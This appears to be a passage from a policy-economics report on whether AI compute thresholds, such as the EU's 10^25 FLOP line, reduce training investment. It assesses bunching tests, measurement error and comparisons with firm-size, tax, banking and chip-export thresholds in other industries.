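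Kleven and Waseem could make that correction because people in Pakistan had no good reason to choose an income just above a tax cutoff. They could take home more by working and earning slightly less, so anyone still in that range was inattentive or unable to adjust. About 90% of the wage earners in those ranges stayed there, as did 50% to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem concluded that without these obstacles, bunching would be ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. Compute has no equivalent range. A developer just above the line gets a slightly better model for its extra money and may be there by choice, so a researcher can't tell whether it was unable to adjust or preferred not to.

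The method also assumes that the rule affects only models near the line. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* describes this assumption as the basis for fitting the curve to everything outside the window. If legal certainty led developers to make all their runs 5% larger, the whole distribution would shift, and the estimator would not detect the change.

### Thirty models

Kleven and Waseem had about a million tax returns a year, enough to fit a curve with ten coefficients. Only about 30 AI models are near any legal threshold.

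The earlier example spread 30 planned runs evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range of compute. If the line is instead in the middle of the range, the range for the EU's threshold runs from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With compliance costs at 1% of the cost of a run, developers would trim runs planned at up to 1.23 times the line to just below it. That again moves about three models, or 2.7 before rounding.

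Whether anyone could notice depends on how accurately outsiders know each model's compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, gives three grades:

| Grade | 90% range around the estimate | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | A factor of 2 |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | A factor of 4 |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | A factor of 8 |

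The top grade includes figures that developers report directly, and the error in these is probably much smaller than a factor of two. For the rest, a factor of two is at best a fair assumption.

With errors of that size, a model just under the line has a 50% chance of an estimate below it. Without trimming, the runs planned between 1 and 1.23 times the line would have had a 44% chance on average. Trimming therefore adds only about six percentage points for each of 2.7 models, which raises the observed count below the line by about 0.2. Random variation alone typically moves that count, which would be around 15, by about 3 in either direction. A researcher would need tens of thousands of models to detect such a small shift.

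Exact figures help a great deal because they let the researcher look at a narrow bin. Without trimming, a bin from 0.89 times the line up to the line should hold 1.5 of the 30 models. With trimming, it would hold about 4. But four or more models would land there by chance about 6% of the time, so finding four would still be weak evidence. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the researcher would have to require at least five models, and trimming on the predicted scale would produce that many only about 40% of the time. With 70 models in the same range, the chance of detecting trimming would be about three in four.

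The gap just above the line adds some information. If four models lie in the narrow bin and none lie between 1 and 1.23 times the line, the probability of a split this lopsided by chance is only about 1.6%. But this result is fragile, because a single model above the line, from one developer that didn't trim its training compute, would raise the probability to about 6%.

The EU's threshold is the more promising place to look. Under The Future Society's cost estimate, the band ends at 1.51 times the EU line, so 5.4 of the 30 models would move. The narrow-bin test would succeed about eight times in ten with exact compute figures, but with estimates that are off by a factor of two, the count below the line would rise by only about 0.6.

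The usual margins of error also fail when numbers are small. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, studies tax kinks that move very few people and shows that the standard interval shrinks to a single point at zero whenever nobody bunches. The interval then excludes any true response above zero, whatever its stated confidence level. With ten models instead of 30, the expected number of movers is 0.9, and none would appear about 41% of the time. A 95% interval would therefore miss the true response at least that often.

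Huang's remedy is to use exact probabilities for the counts and add an allowance for how much the density might change inside the window. Huang's theory covers kinks, but exact counting also works at a notch. If four of 30 models fall in the narrow bin, the 95% interval for the expected number there is about 1.1 to 9.2. Subtracting the 1.5 models expected without trimming leaves an excess of between zero and nearly eight. That range is consistent with no trimming, and also with developers trimming every run planned at between 1 and 1.8 times the line.

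### Who has exact figures

*Bunching* (Kleven 2016), a review of the method, links its rapid spread to the growing supply of administrative data. The closest equivalent in AI is the *Model Documentation Form*, which providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice keep for each model. It records training compute to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25. The Commission's AI Office can request that figure, but national authorities can get only the order of magnitude, which would put every model from 10^25 to 10^26 in one bin. The AI Office is therefore better placed than any outsider to run a bunching test on European data.

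An excess of models reported just below the line might reflect optimistic estimates rather than a change in training. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method of estimating compute that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, a wider margin than the 23% band in the example. A provider could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a run that used 1.2 × 10^25.

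The guidelines also don't require providers to count compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data, on the larger model in distillation (where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs), or on separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer slightly over the line could publish the synthetic data it generated and bring its reported compute below the line without spending less.

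Kleven and Waseem faced a similar problem. They compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, and found that about two-thirds of wage earners' response was real. The documentation form allows a comparable check because it asks for the number of chip-days, but providers need to give only one significant figure. At 40% utilisation, a run of exactly 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 H100-days and a run 20% larger takes about 347,000. A provider could enter both as 3 × 10^5. Asking for a second significant figure would make the check much more useful.

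### What imitates bunching

Chance and measurement error can easily make developers appear to be staying below a limit, as Epoch AI's list of large models shows. Most of the list's figures are outside estimates. Of the 23 models it puts between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, five lie between 3.4 and 3.8 × 10^25, and none lies between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10^25. If each of the five had been equally likely to fall on either side of 4 × 10^25, there would have been only a 3% chance of all five falling below it. No law has a limit there, but if one did, this pattern could be mistaken for evidence that developers were avoiding it. Epoch AI grades only one of the five estimates, for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, as high-precision.

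A line like this, with no legal force, is a placebo threshold. This example is unfair in one respect, because the line was picked after looking at the list. In a proper placebo test, researchers fix the lines in advance, use the same bins and window at each, and check whether the result at the legal line stands out. If the legal line were no different from 19 placebo lines, it would have a one in 20 chance of giving the most extreme result. A tenfold range has room for only about five separate windows of the width used here, so the lowest probability that placebo lines in that range can give is about one in six. Narrower windows would allow more lines, but each window would contain fewer models.

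Six models on the list have estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU's actual threshold. An even spread would put about two in that range, and if the rule led developers to trim their training runs, there should be a gap. The cluster doesn't prove that the rule failed to deter anyone, because Epoch AI was searching for models above the line, the newest entries predate the EU's duties, and Epoch AI placed one of the six, Inflection-2.5, at the line by assumption.

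Another of the six is Inflection-2, whose developer reported its compute as 10^25 operations in November 2023, before the EU's threshold became public. Companies and legislators both like round numbers, so models could cluster near 10^25 without any law. Choosing round numbers for model size and training data can have the same effect. For example, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line.

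Round numbers were a bigger problem for Kleven and Waseem, since almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in even thousands. They measured the excess of people reporting equally round incomes that weren't tax cutoffs, and subtracted it from the excess at the cutoffs. For compute, the best comparison is 10^24, the nearest power of ten without a major legal role. It is a poor match for 10^26, because the companies that train models at 10^24 are mostly smaller and have different habits.

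A peak caused by standard cluster sizes is harder to distinguish from one caused by the law. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days completes about 1.04 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 9.8 × 10^24 at 38%, so many developers with similar clusters and schedules could land near the EU's line of 10^25. Comparing the same compute bins over time can help separate the two causes. When those developers switch to B200s, the same number of chips and days gives about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. A peak caused by cluster size should therefore move with the hardware, while one caused by the law should stay at the line as long as the legal threshold is unchanged.

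Researchers can also remove the effect of a lasting preference for round numbers by subtracting the excess in a bin before the rule from the excess in the same bin afterwards. But hardly any models near either line predate the rules, so there is almost no earlier data for this comparison.

As the frontier approaches a line, there are many models below it and few or none above, whatever the law requires. In Epoch AI's dataset, the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3 in February 2025, so a bunching test at 10^26 one month earlier would have found no models above the line. Even in April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and only two above 10^26, the American line. A smooth curve fitted to the models below that line and extended across it would predict far too many above.

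Waiting solves part of this problem, because once the frontier has moved well past 10^26, ordinary growth fills in the space above the line, while a gap caused by the rule should remain. A researcher can also measure each model's distance from the largest run of its year and check whether the number of models drops at the same distance in years when no legal line was nearby. If it does, the drop is explained by closeness to the frontier rather than by the rule.

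Rounding in outsiders' estimates is simpler to address. Researchers can repeat the test using only models whose developers report either total compute or both model size and training data. If a cluster disappears, the estimates probably caused it, but one that remains could still be a round-number effect. The smaller sample also makes every result less certain.

The most convincing test would be a change in the legal threshold. Kleven and Waseem studied such a change, a 2008 reform that replaced the notches for wage earners. The excess of taxpayers below the old cutoffs disappeared, as did the shortage above them. If the Commission ever moves the EU's threshold, an odd figure such as 3 × 10^25 would be more informative than 10^26, which is as round as the current 10^25. If models then gathered below 3 × 10^25 and the old group at 10^25 dispersed, neither round numbers nor cluster sizes could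 easily explain the shift.

### How large a response does an excess imply?

If a test passes all these checks, the excess would be good evidence that some developers responded, but economists disagree about whether it can also show how much. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that it can't unless the researcher adds assumptions that the data can't confirm.

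The excess depends both on how far developers are willing to trim and on how many of them had planned runs within that distance of the line. The researcher sees only the result, since the trimmed runs never took place at their planned size. One equation can't determine two unknown quantities. The same excess of 2.7 models fits each of these cases:

| Planned runs per tenfold range, inside the band | Band ends at | Largest cut | Compliance cost as a share of a run, b = 0.5 |
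|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.11 × T | 10% | 0.25% |
| 30 | 1.23 × T | 19% | 1% |
| 15 | 1.51 × T | 34% | 3.5% |

The implied cost differs fourteenfold between the top and bottom rows. According to Blomquist and colleagues, fitting a smooth curve doesn't remove the uncertainty, because extending the curve across the window means assuming how many planned runs were there. They prove that for a tax kink, any positive size of response is consistent with the same observed incomes under some distribution of people's preferences.

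Saez and Kleven defended the usual approach on the grounds that almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this reasoning is circular, because the distance is short only if the response is small, and the response is what the researcher is trying to measure. The reasoning is not entirely circular for compute thresholds, because published estimates of compliance costs imply that the band ends between 1.03 and 1.51 times the line, which gives a researcher some outside reason to think the distance is short. But those estimates are rough, and a researcher who relies on them cannot also test them.

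Weaker assumptions can make estimates much less precise. Blomquist and colleagues used the same American tax data as Saez to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in reported income when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1%. They assumed only that the hidden density lay between its values at the two edges of the window. With a window of $1,000 on either side of the kink, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144. With $4,000 on either side, the range was 0 to 1.5, which barely narrowed down the elasticity.

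Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree about kinks but show that the empty interval above a notch can reveal the size of the response. Compute thresholds are notches, so this method could apply to them. If every developer trims runs planned at up to 1.23 times the line and trains larger ones as planned, the smallest run above the gap marks where trimming stops, and the number of hidden runs no longer matters. Blomquist and colleagues accept the argument for the standard model of taxpayers but doubt its practical value, because real data rarely contain a clean gap.

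The width of any gap above the line would be hard to measure precisely. With 30 models in a tenfold range, neighbouring models are on average 8% apart even without a rule. If the rule cleared models from the line up to 1.23 times the line, the first model above that band would therefore typically lie at about 1.33 times the line. Developers also differ in their compliance costs and in how much they value extra capability. Those with the least reason to cut compute to stay below the line would still train models inside the gap, which would blur its edge.

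Song (2024) restores a single answer by assuming that the density without the rule is analytic, which means it is so smooth that the shape of the curve in one stretch determines its shape everywhere else. If the assumption is true, extending the curve across the window is valid. A sample of thirty models could never be enough to test the assumption, and it would describe the density poorly if a new generation of chips caused a jump in the number of models.

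The approach in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (Goff, 2022) suits compute better. Goff assumes only that the hidden distribution has a certain rounded shape, and reports a range for the average response of those who bunch. Researchers can check the shape against a reference distribution, such as incomes before a reform, after the line has moved, or in a place without the rule. Goff tried this on 27 published bunching papers. Two-thirds already included a reference distribution, and the shape assumption was usually well supported. For AI models, the reference would have to come from a period or a group of developers that the rule didn't affect, so the shortage of earlier data is a problem here too. Still, a range that reflects this uncertainty is more useful than a precise figure that depends on a polynomial.

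Another response is to settle for a narrower estimate. The economist Dylan Moore shows that a treasury can use the existing distribution of incomes to work out how moving a tax bracket would change its revenue, without knowing the elasticity. That may be enough for a finance minister, but a compute threshold isn't meant to raise revenue, and Moore's method avoids estimating the response that matters here, which is the effect on investment.

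Even if we knew the trimming band, we would not know how much money developers had withheld. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf fitted different economic models to the same bunching in American drug insurance and got very different predictions of how spending would respond to other contracts. An excess of 2.7 AI models below 10^26 could likewise reflect either trimming or relabelling. Trimming would cut spending on those runs by the roughly $60 million estimated earlier, or 0.8% of what all 30 runs would cost, while relabelling would not change spending.

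## What thresholds did in other industries

Too few AI models are near a legal threshold to show much about its effects, but governments have set similar thresholds in labour, tax and banking law for decades, and economists can study thousands of firms near them. In this section, training investment still means the cost of one training run, for which other industries offer only rough equivalents, such as staff, patents, capital and chip speed.

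### The firms with 49 workers

French firms take on extra duties at 50 employees. They must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits under a formal plan and send the labour ministry details of their employment contracts every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied this threshold using tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and based its main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturers. Many more firms reported 49 employees than 50, and the shortage of firms above the threshold continued up to about 59 employees.

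Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so plotting the number of firms against their size on logarithmic scales gives a straight downward line. In France, that line breaks at 50 workers and resumes at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues interpret the lower level as a cost that grows with every worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They also find a fixed benefit worth 94% of one worker's annual pay, perhaps because the paperwork helps firms organise themselves. At 59 workers, the net cost is about 0.7% of payroll.

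The 2.3% depends on an assumption about how quickly extra workers become less productive. Under other plausible assumptions, it could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.9%. The headline loss of 3.4% of GDP also depends on French wages being slow to fall. If wages adjusted freely, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of compliance. Output lost because firms are the wrong size would be only 0.02% of GDP.

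It's also unclear whether firms that reported 49 workers really had 49. Employers enter their own headcount on the tax form, and the tax office generally doesn't check it. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, reconstructed the headcount from social-security records, which list each employee, and the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than the records show rises from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Leaving out exactly one worker becomes more common at a true size of 50, leaving out two becomes more common at 51, and so on, so employers seem to be reporting 49 whatever their real size.

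This also seems to have helped them avoid the duties. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reaches 50, but doesn't jump when the reconstructed workforce, measured in full-time equivalents, reaches 50. Garicano and colleagues had thought cheating unlikely, given the fines and prison sentences for lying to the authorities. They also saw a less clear drop at 50 in social-security data. Askenazy and colleagues followed the tax form's definition of headcount more closely, and random errors wouldn't produce the step-by-step pattern they found, so their explanation of the peak is more convincing. If they are right, much of the best-known bunching in labour economics reflects how firms report their headcount rather than how many people they employ.

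A Chinese tax rule prompted firms both to do more R&D and to relabel other spending as R&D. It gave large tax cuts to firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on R&D, so firms wanted to report more, whereas an AI developer near a compute threshold would want to report less. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses administrative tax records and a model of firms' choices to estimate that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled spending and that doubling real R&D would raise a firm's productivity by 9%. Some of the relabelled money was administrative spending, according to an earlier summary (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The split between real and relabelled R&D depends on the model, because a firm might also have actually shifted money from administration to research.

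In both countries, firms themselves reported the figure that determined how the law treated them, as AI developers do. The French researchers could check that figure against a second record that employers had little reason to falsify. Chip-hours might allow a similar check for AI.

### Did firms invest less?

The study closest to the question about AI training is *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), which tracked patenting by 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms that patent dips just below 50 employees.

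Other differences between firms could cause such a dip, so Aghion and colleagues also studied what happened when a firm's export markets grew for reasons outside its control. Among 20,640 manufacturing exporters, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less. Misreported headcounts don't easily explain this, because a firm with 55 workers that declares 49 would probably patent more than a true 49-worker firm, which would tend to hide the dip.

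The model treats the duties as a tax on the profits of every firm above the threshold. A firm with 50 workers has about 14 product lines, and each successful innovation adds one. When a firm crosses the threshold, it owes the tax on all its product lines. With a tax of 2.6%, a firm one step below the threshold loses about 37% of the gain from its next innovation and innovates about 60% less. A firm already above the threshold loses only 2.6% of each gain and innovates about 5% less.

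Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. Most of that comes from the small reduction among the many firms above the line, and much less from the deep dip just below it. The 2.6% tax is uncertain. They infer it from how quickly patenting rises with firm size, which they estimate at 1.80 below the line and 1.71 above it, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.04. If the two estimates are independent, their difference is smaller than its standard error. Other methods give a tax of between 1% and 5%. The evidence that firms near the line held back on innovation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the economy-wide estimate.

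The duties seem to discourage only incremental patents. A firm that expects to pass 50 workers anyway has a reason to pursue a project large enough to take it well past that number. An AI developer might likewise replace a training run at 1.1 times a threshold with one at twice the threshold, and so spend more on the run.

A threshold in American accounting rules also led some firms to invest less. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's managers and outside auditor to test its financial controls and report on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) was below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that between 2003 and 2008 some companies stayed below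 the threshold by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders, reducing the number of shares held by outsiders and disclosing more bad news.

Only the first of these cuts investment. The others reduce the public float directly, by shrinking the pool of outside shares or lowering their price. A struggling company might do several of these things even if there were no rule, so the study is better evidence that some firms respond to the rule than of how much investment the economy lost.

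### When the line moves or disappears

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted these small companies from the auditor's part of the duty, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). Bunching below $75 million was modest from 2003 to 2009 and almost absent from 2010 to 2015, even though a permanent exemption should be worth more than a postponement. Companies may have been willing to stay small for another year while they waited to see whether the duty would apply, but not to stay small permanently. Compliance may also have become cheaper as auditors gained experience.

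The Dodd-Frank Act also set asset thresholds for banks. At $10 billion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises a bank, and the bank's debit-card fees are limited. At $50 billion, banks originally faced stricter rules meant to protect the financial system. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which criticizes such thresholds, notes that banks respond by clustering below them, restructuring, or growing through mergers. A merger can take a bank far enough past a threshold to spread the fixed costs of compliance over a larger business.

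In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used this clustering to estimate what the rules cost. Columbia Business School describes their data as 19 years of bank reports. They found substantial costs, but significantly lower ones than banks had reported. Like the other estimates from bunching, theirs depends on a model of how large the banks would otherwise have been, and few banks are near $50 billion in assets. A bank can also stay below a threshold by selling loans, which reduces its assets without taking money away from the borrowers.

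In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion threshold, and in 2019 regulators followed with tiers that included new thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion. Between 2016 and 2023, bunching just below $50 billion declined, and some appeared just below the two new thresholds. Because the bunching moved with the law, a preference for round numbers can't easily explain it, though the pandemic also changed bank balance sheets in those years. Some banks still limit their growth to stay below a threshold, even though banks may want to grow, as Hyperdimensional pointed out.

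From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher if the annual depreciation of their capital exceeded €50,500. Finland then abolished the threshold. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studied all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016. It found that while the threshold existed, there were 18% fewer firms above it than there would otherwise have been, and that the shortage extended to firms more than eight times the threshold. A bunching test, which covers only firms near the threshold, would have missed most of this shortage.

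A firm that holds back this year starts from a smaller base next year, and the shortfall accumulates. In the simplest version of their theory, small firms grow past the line with probability q each year, large firms fall back below it with probability h, and the rule deters a fraction p of those that would have crossed. In the long run,

share of firms above the line = (1 − p)q ÷ [(1 − p)q + h]

If q and h are both 10% and the rule deters a fifth of crossings, the share falls from 50% to 44%.

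Jysmä and colleagues used only data from before the reform to predict the distribution without the tax, and their prediction closely matched what happened afterwards. Their other main result, that the tax reduced affected firms' employment, capital and value added by about 10%, is less certain. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate, which compares changes in taxed and untaxed firms, shows almost no effect. Nearly all of the 10% comes from a correction for firms that had stayed below the threshold because of the tax. The correction assumes that these firms resembled the average firm below the threshold, and it overstates the effect if they were larger.

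### Chips built to the limit

The closest technical parallel is US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022, the US government began to require a licence to sell a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The government measured processing performance as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) gives the performance limit as 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion, was just above it.

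A chip needed to stay below only one of the two limits, so Nvidia kept the processors fast and slowed the links, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China, according to Fierce Electronics.

On 17 October 2023, the government dropped the test of link speed and added limits on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip. Zhang, writing for Tencent Technology, reports that a chip with performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever its density, and that lower limits applied to denser chips. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed three replacements. Tom's Hardware reported that these were reaching the Chinese market early the next year.

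| Chip | Limits it was designed around | Chip's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (late 2022) | Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
| H800 (2023) | Same | Slower links than the H100 |
| H20 (early 2024) | Performance of 2,400; density of 3.2 | 2,368; 2.9 |
| L20 (2024) | Density of 3.2 | 3.13, with performance of 1,912 |
| L2 (2024) | Performance of 1,600 | 1,544, with density of 5.2 |

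Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the specifications of the three newer chips. The H20 came within 1.4% of its performance limit, and SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Nvidia had first cut link speed and kept performance. Once the rule no longer counted link speed, Nvidia restored it and cut performance instead. Guru3D lists the H20's links at 900 gigabytes per second. AI developers could respond to a compute threshold in the same way, by shifting work to training stages that it doesn't count.

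This isn't evidence that Nvidia invested less. The H20 uses the same basic silicon as the H100, with its processing performance cut to about 15% of the H100's, and Nvidia continued to sell the full H100 elsewhere. Nvidia also had far more to lose by exceeding the threshold than an AI developer does, since without a licence it would have lost the sale. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, with b = 0.5, a developer would cut a planned run to 15% of its size only if the duties cost at least about 38% of the run. For a threshold at 10^26, that would be nearly half a billion dollars, while the highest published estimate of the duties' cost is $1.4 million.

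### Which conditions carry over

| Case | Cost or benefit at stake | Firms or models | Speed through the line | Measurement | How long the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French duties at 50 employees | About 0.7% of payroll a year at 59 workers | About 200,000 manufacturers | Usually years | Declared by the firm, rarely checked | Decades |
| Chinese R&D tax cut | Large tax cut for being above | Thousands of firms | Firms can adjust spending yearly | Partly relabelled by firms | Reformed in 2008 |
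| US accounting rules | Substantial, partly fixed | Thousands of small listed firms | Depends on share price | Market value of outside shares | Postponed repeatedly; permanent exemption in 2010 |
| US bank rules | Less than banks reported | Few near $50 billion | Slow, except by merger | Regulatory reports | $50 billion line raised in 2018 |
| Finnish payroll tax | 2.5 percentage points on payroll tax | All Finnish firms near the line | Usually years | Tax accounts | 36 years |
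| Chip export controls | Loss of the sale without a licence | A few chip designers | One step per chip design | Exact specifications | Changed after a year |
| AI at 10^26 | 0.02% to 0.74% of a run at the line | Three or four known models above | Weeks at the frontier | Developer's own estimate | State laws face federal challenge |
| AI at 10^25 | About 5% of a run at the line | About 30 known models above | Weeks at the frontier, longer for others | Estimate accurate to within 30% | No end date, but the Commission can move the line |

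The French duties add about the same percentage to payroll costs as the 10^26 threshold adds to the cost of a training run, by the highest estimate. A small percentage cost can therefore be enough to make some firms hold back. But the French cost recurs every year and grows with the workforce, while most duties under AI law cost a roughly fixed amount. Since most of the French loss in innovation comes from firms well above 50 employees, the 5.7% estimate is a poor guide to AI training. It would have been a closer guide to SB 1047, whose penalties would have risen with a model's compute cost.

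The largest difference is the speed of growth. A firm that adds 5% to its staff each year takes almost four years to grow from 49 workers to 59. A developer's training runs, if they grow 4.5-fold a year, increase by the same proportion in about six weeks.

This also limits how far the Finnish result applies, because that result requires firms to keep moving across the line in both directions. If frontier developers never fall back below a threshold, h is zero, and the formula gives a long-run share of 100% above the line for any p below 1. Deterrence then only delays the crossing. But a mid-sized developer that trains several models a year, some above 10^25 operations and some below, could hold back repeatedly.

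Evidence is mixed on whether a duty must be permanent to affect investment. The Finnish threshold had decades to change the distribution of firms, but companies bunched more under the American accounting rule when it only postponed their duty. Legal uncertainty might lead an AI developer to wait in the same way, especially while the federal government is challenging state laws. But a small listed company could wait a year without losing much, whereas a frontier developer that kept its training runs at last year's size would fall behind its rivals.

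The number of firms affects what researchers can detect more than it affects what developers do. A 0.7% cost left a visible gap among 200,000 French manufacturers, but the same gap among 30 AI models could easily be chance. An auditor with a developer's chip logs could check its compute more exactly than an inspector could check a French firm's headcount, but the EU's 30% margin on compute estimates leaves developers room to choose favourable ones.

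These cases make an effect on the largest developers' investment seem less likely, because those developers grow too fast to stay near a threshold and the compliance costs are small and mostly fixed. The bank study is another reason to discount high estimates of compliance costs from the affected companies. Nvidia's chips are evidence that engineers will design around whatever a law counts, but not that developers will spend less.

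The French patent study and the American accounting study both suggest that some firms give up real investment to avoid duties. Readers should therefore expect a larger effect on investment by smaller developers near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For these developers, the duties cost more relative to the training run than the French duties cost employers relative to payroll.

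## Comparing firms, countries and dates

Besides looking for a gap at the compute threshold, a researcher can compare developers that a rule affects with those it doesn't, countries with and without the rule, or the days before and after the rule appeared. Economists' standard methods for these comparisons are, respectively, difference-in-differences, synthetic control and the share-price event study. In this section, training investment means a developer's annual spending on final training runs, unless a study measures something else.

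### Developers near the line and far from it

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups change over the same period:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

To forecast what covered developers would have spent without the rule, the researcher adds the second bracket to what they spent beforehand. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) derives the formula from three assumptions. The main one, called parallel trends, is that both groups' spending would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The other two are that covered developers hadn't reacted before the rule began, and that each group's legal status is recorded correctly, so that a developer counted as uncovered is really unaffected.

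The most promising comparison for a compute threshold is between mid-sized developers whose next training run would use close to 10^25 operations and developers whose runs stay far below that. Both groups rent the same chips and read the same research, so a change in chip prices, for example, would affect both and largely cancel out of the comparison. Frontier developers make a worse comparison group because the law covers them too, even if they have little reason to shrink their training runs.

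A threshold covers developers because their training runs are large, which makes them hard to compare with uncovered developers. In an invented example, a covered developer's spending rises from $200 million to $500 million while an uncovered one's rises from $40 million to $110 million. The covered developer's increase is $230 million larger, so the rule appears to have raised investment. But covered spending grew 2.5-fold and uncovered spending 2.75-fold, so in proportional terms the rule appears to have cut investment by 9%. When groups differ this much in size, their spending trends can't be parallel in both dollars and proportion.

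Comparing proportional changes suits spending that grows exponentially, but it assumes that large and small developers would grow at the same rate without the law. If the covered group would have grown 3.5-fold anyway and the uncovered group threefold, the estimate is wrong by 17% after one year. That error is more than twice the expected cut in spending in the earlier model, which was about 7% in the year a developer crosses a threshold, even with compliance costs at 5% of the cost of a training run.

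A comparison of dates can also miss cuts that developers made before a law applied. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the usual "no anticipation" assumption, taken literally, means only that the future can't affect the past. Researchers need the stronger assumption that nobody changes their behaviour on learning that a policy is planned. Developers knew about the EU's threshold for 20 months before it applied. If one of them had already cut its spending by 10% by July 2025 and made no further cut in August, a comparison of those two months would show no effect. Researchers could move the "before" period back to November 2023, but hardly any developer had trained a model near 10^25 FLOP by then.

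### A law that reaches every seller

Comparing European developers with American ones would not avoid these problems, because the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they offer an AI system in the EU, as Morningstar's *The EU AI Act is Coming into Force* explains. In *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), the Center for AI Policy expected large American companies to stay in the European market and generally comply with the Act even in their operations at home. France's Mistral and OpenAI, for example, would therefore be under the same rule.

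Studies of European regulation mostly measure things that have a location, such as patents and start-up funding. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, study patent applications around three EU policies: the data protection law GDPR, the Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. They date the AI Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021. For patents, they compare the average for 2016–20 with 2021 alone, and for research spending they compare 2018–20 with 2021–23. Their figures allow several difference-in-differences estimates:

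| Outcome around the 2021 proposal | Change in the EU | Change in the comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, against the US | +97.9% | +78.6% | +19.3 points |
| AI patents, against the rest of the world | +97.9% | +102.3% | −4.4 points |
| AI patents with an international team or owners, against the US | +126.7% | +104.9% | +21.8 points |
| R&D as a share of GDP, against the US | +4.4% | +10.5% | −6.1 points |

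Tomić and Dragičević emphasise the first and third rows and conclude that the EU outperformed the US on AI. The sign changes when the comparison group is the rest of the world, and also for R&D, the outcome closest to investment. They reply that the transatlantic R&D gap had been widening since 2005 and didn't widen faster in 2021, a good reason not to blame the Act for the last row. The same caution should apply to the patents. When they reran the test with a false date three years before the proposal, AI patenting was already shifting. They interpret this as companies anticipating the law, but it could equally mean that the trends were never parallel.

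The study also can't separate the effect of regulation from that of subsidies. The EU introduced the Act alongside the €43 billion Chips Act and other research funding, and the correlation over time between the Act and this industrial policy is above 0.95. Tomić and Dragičević therefore treat the result as the effect of the whole package. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute only about 2% of the R&D gap between the EU and the US to the strictness of regulation, with a 95% interval from −4% to about 10%. That estimate uses an OECD index of general product-market rules, which doesn't measure how strictly a country regulates AI.

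For compute thresholds, the date is the most serious problem. The April 2021 proposal contained no compute threshold, and lawmakers added one only in the final negotiations more than two years later. At the time of the proposal, the best-known large language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had used about 3 × 10^23 operations, or about a thirtieth of the 10^25 threshold adopted later. European inventors were therefore not reacting to the cost of crossing that threshold in 2021.

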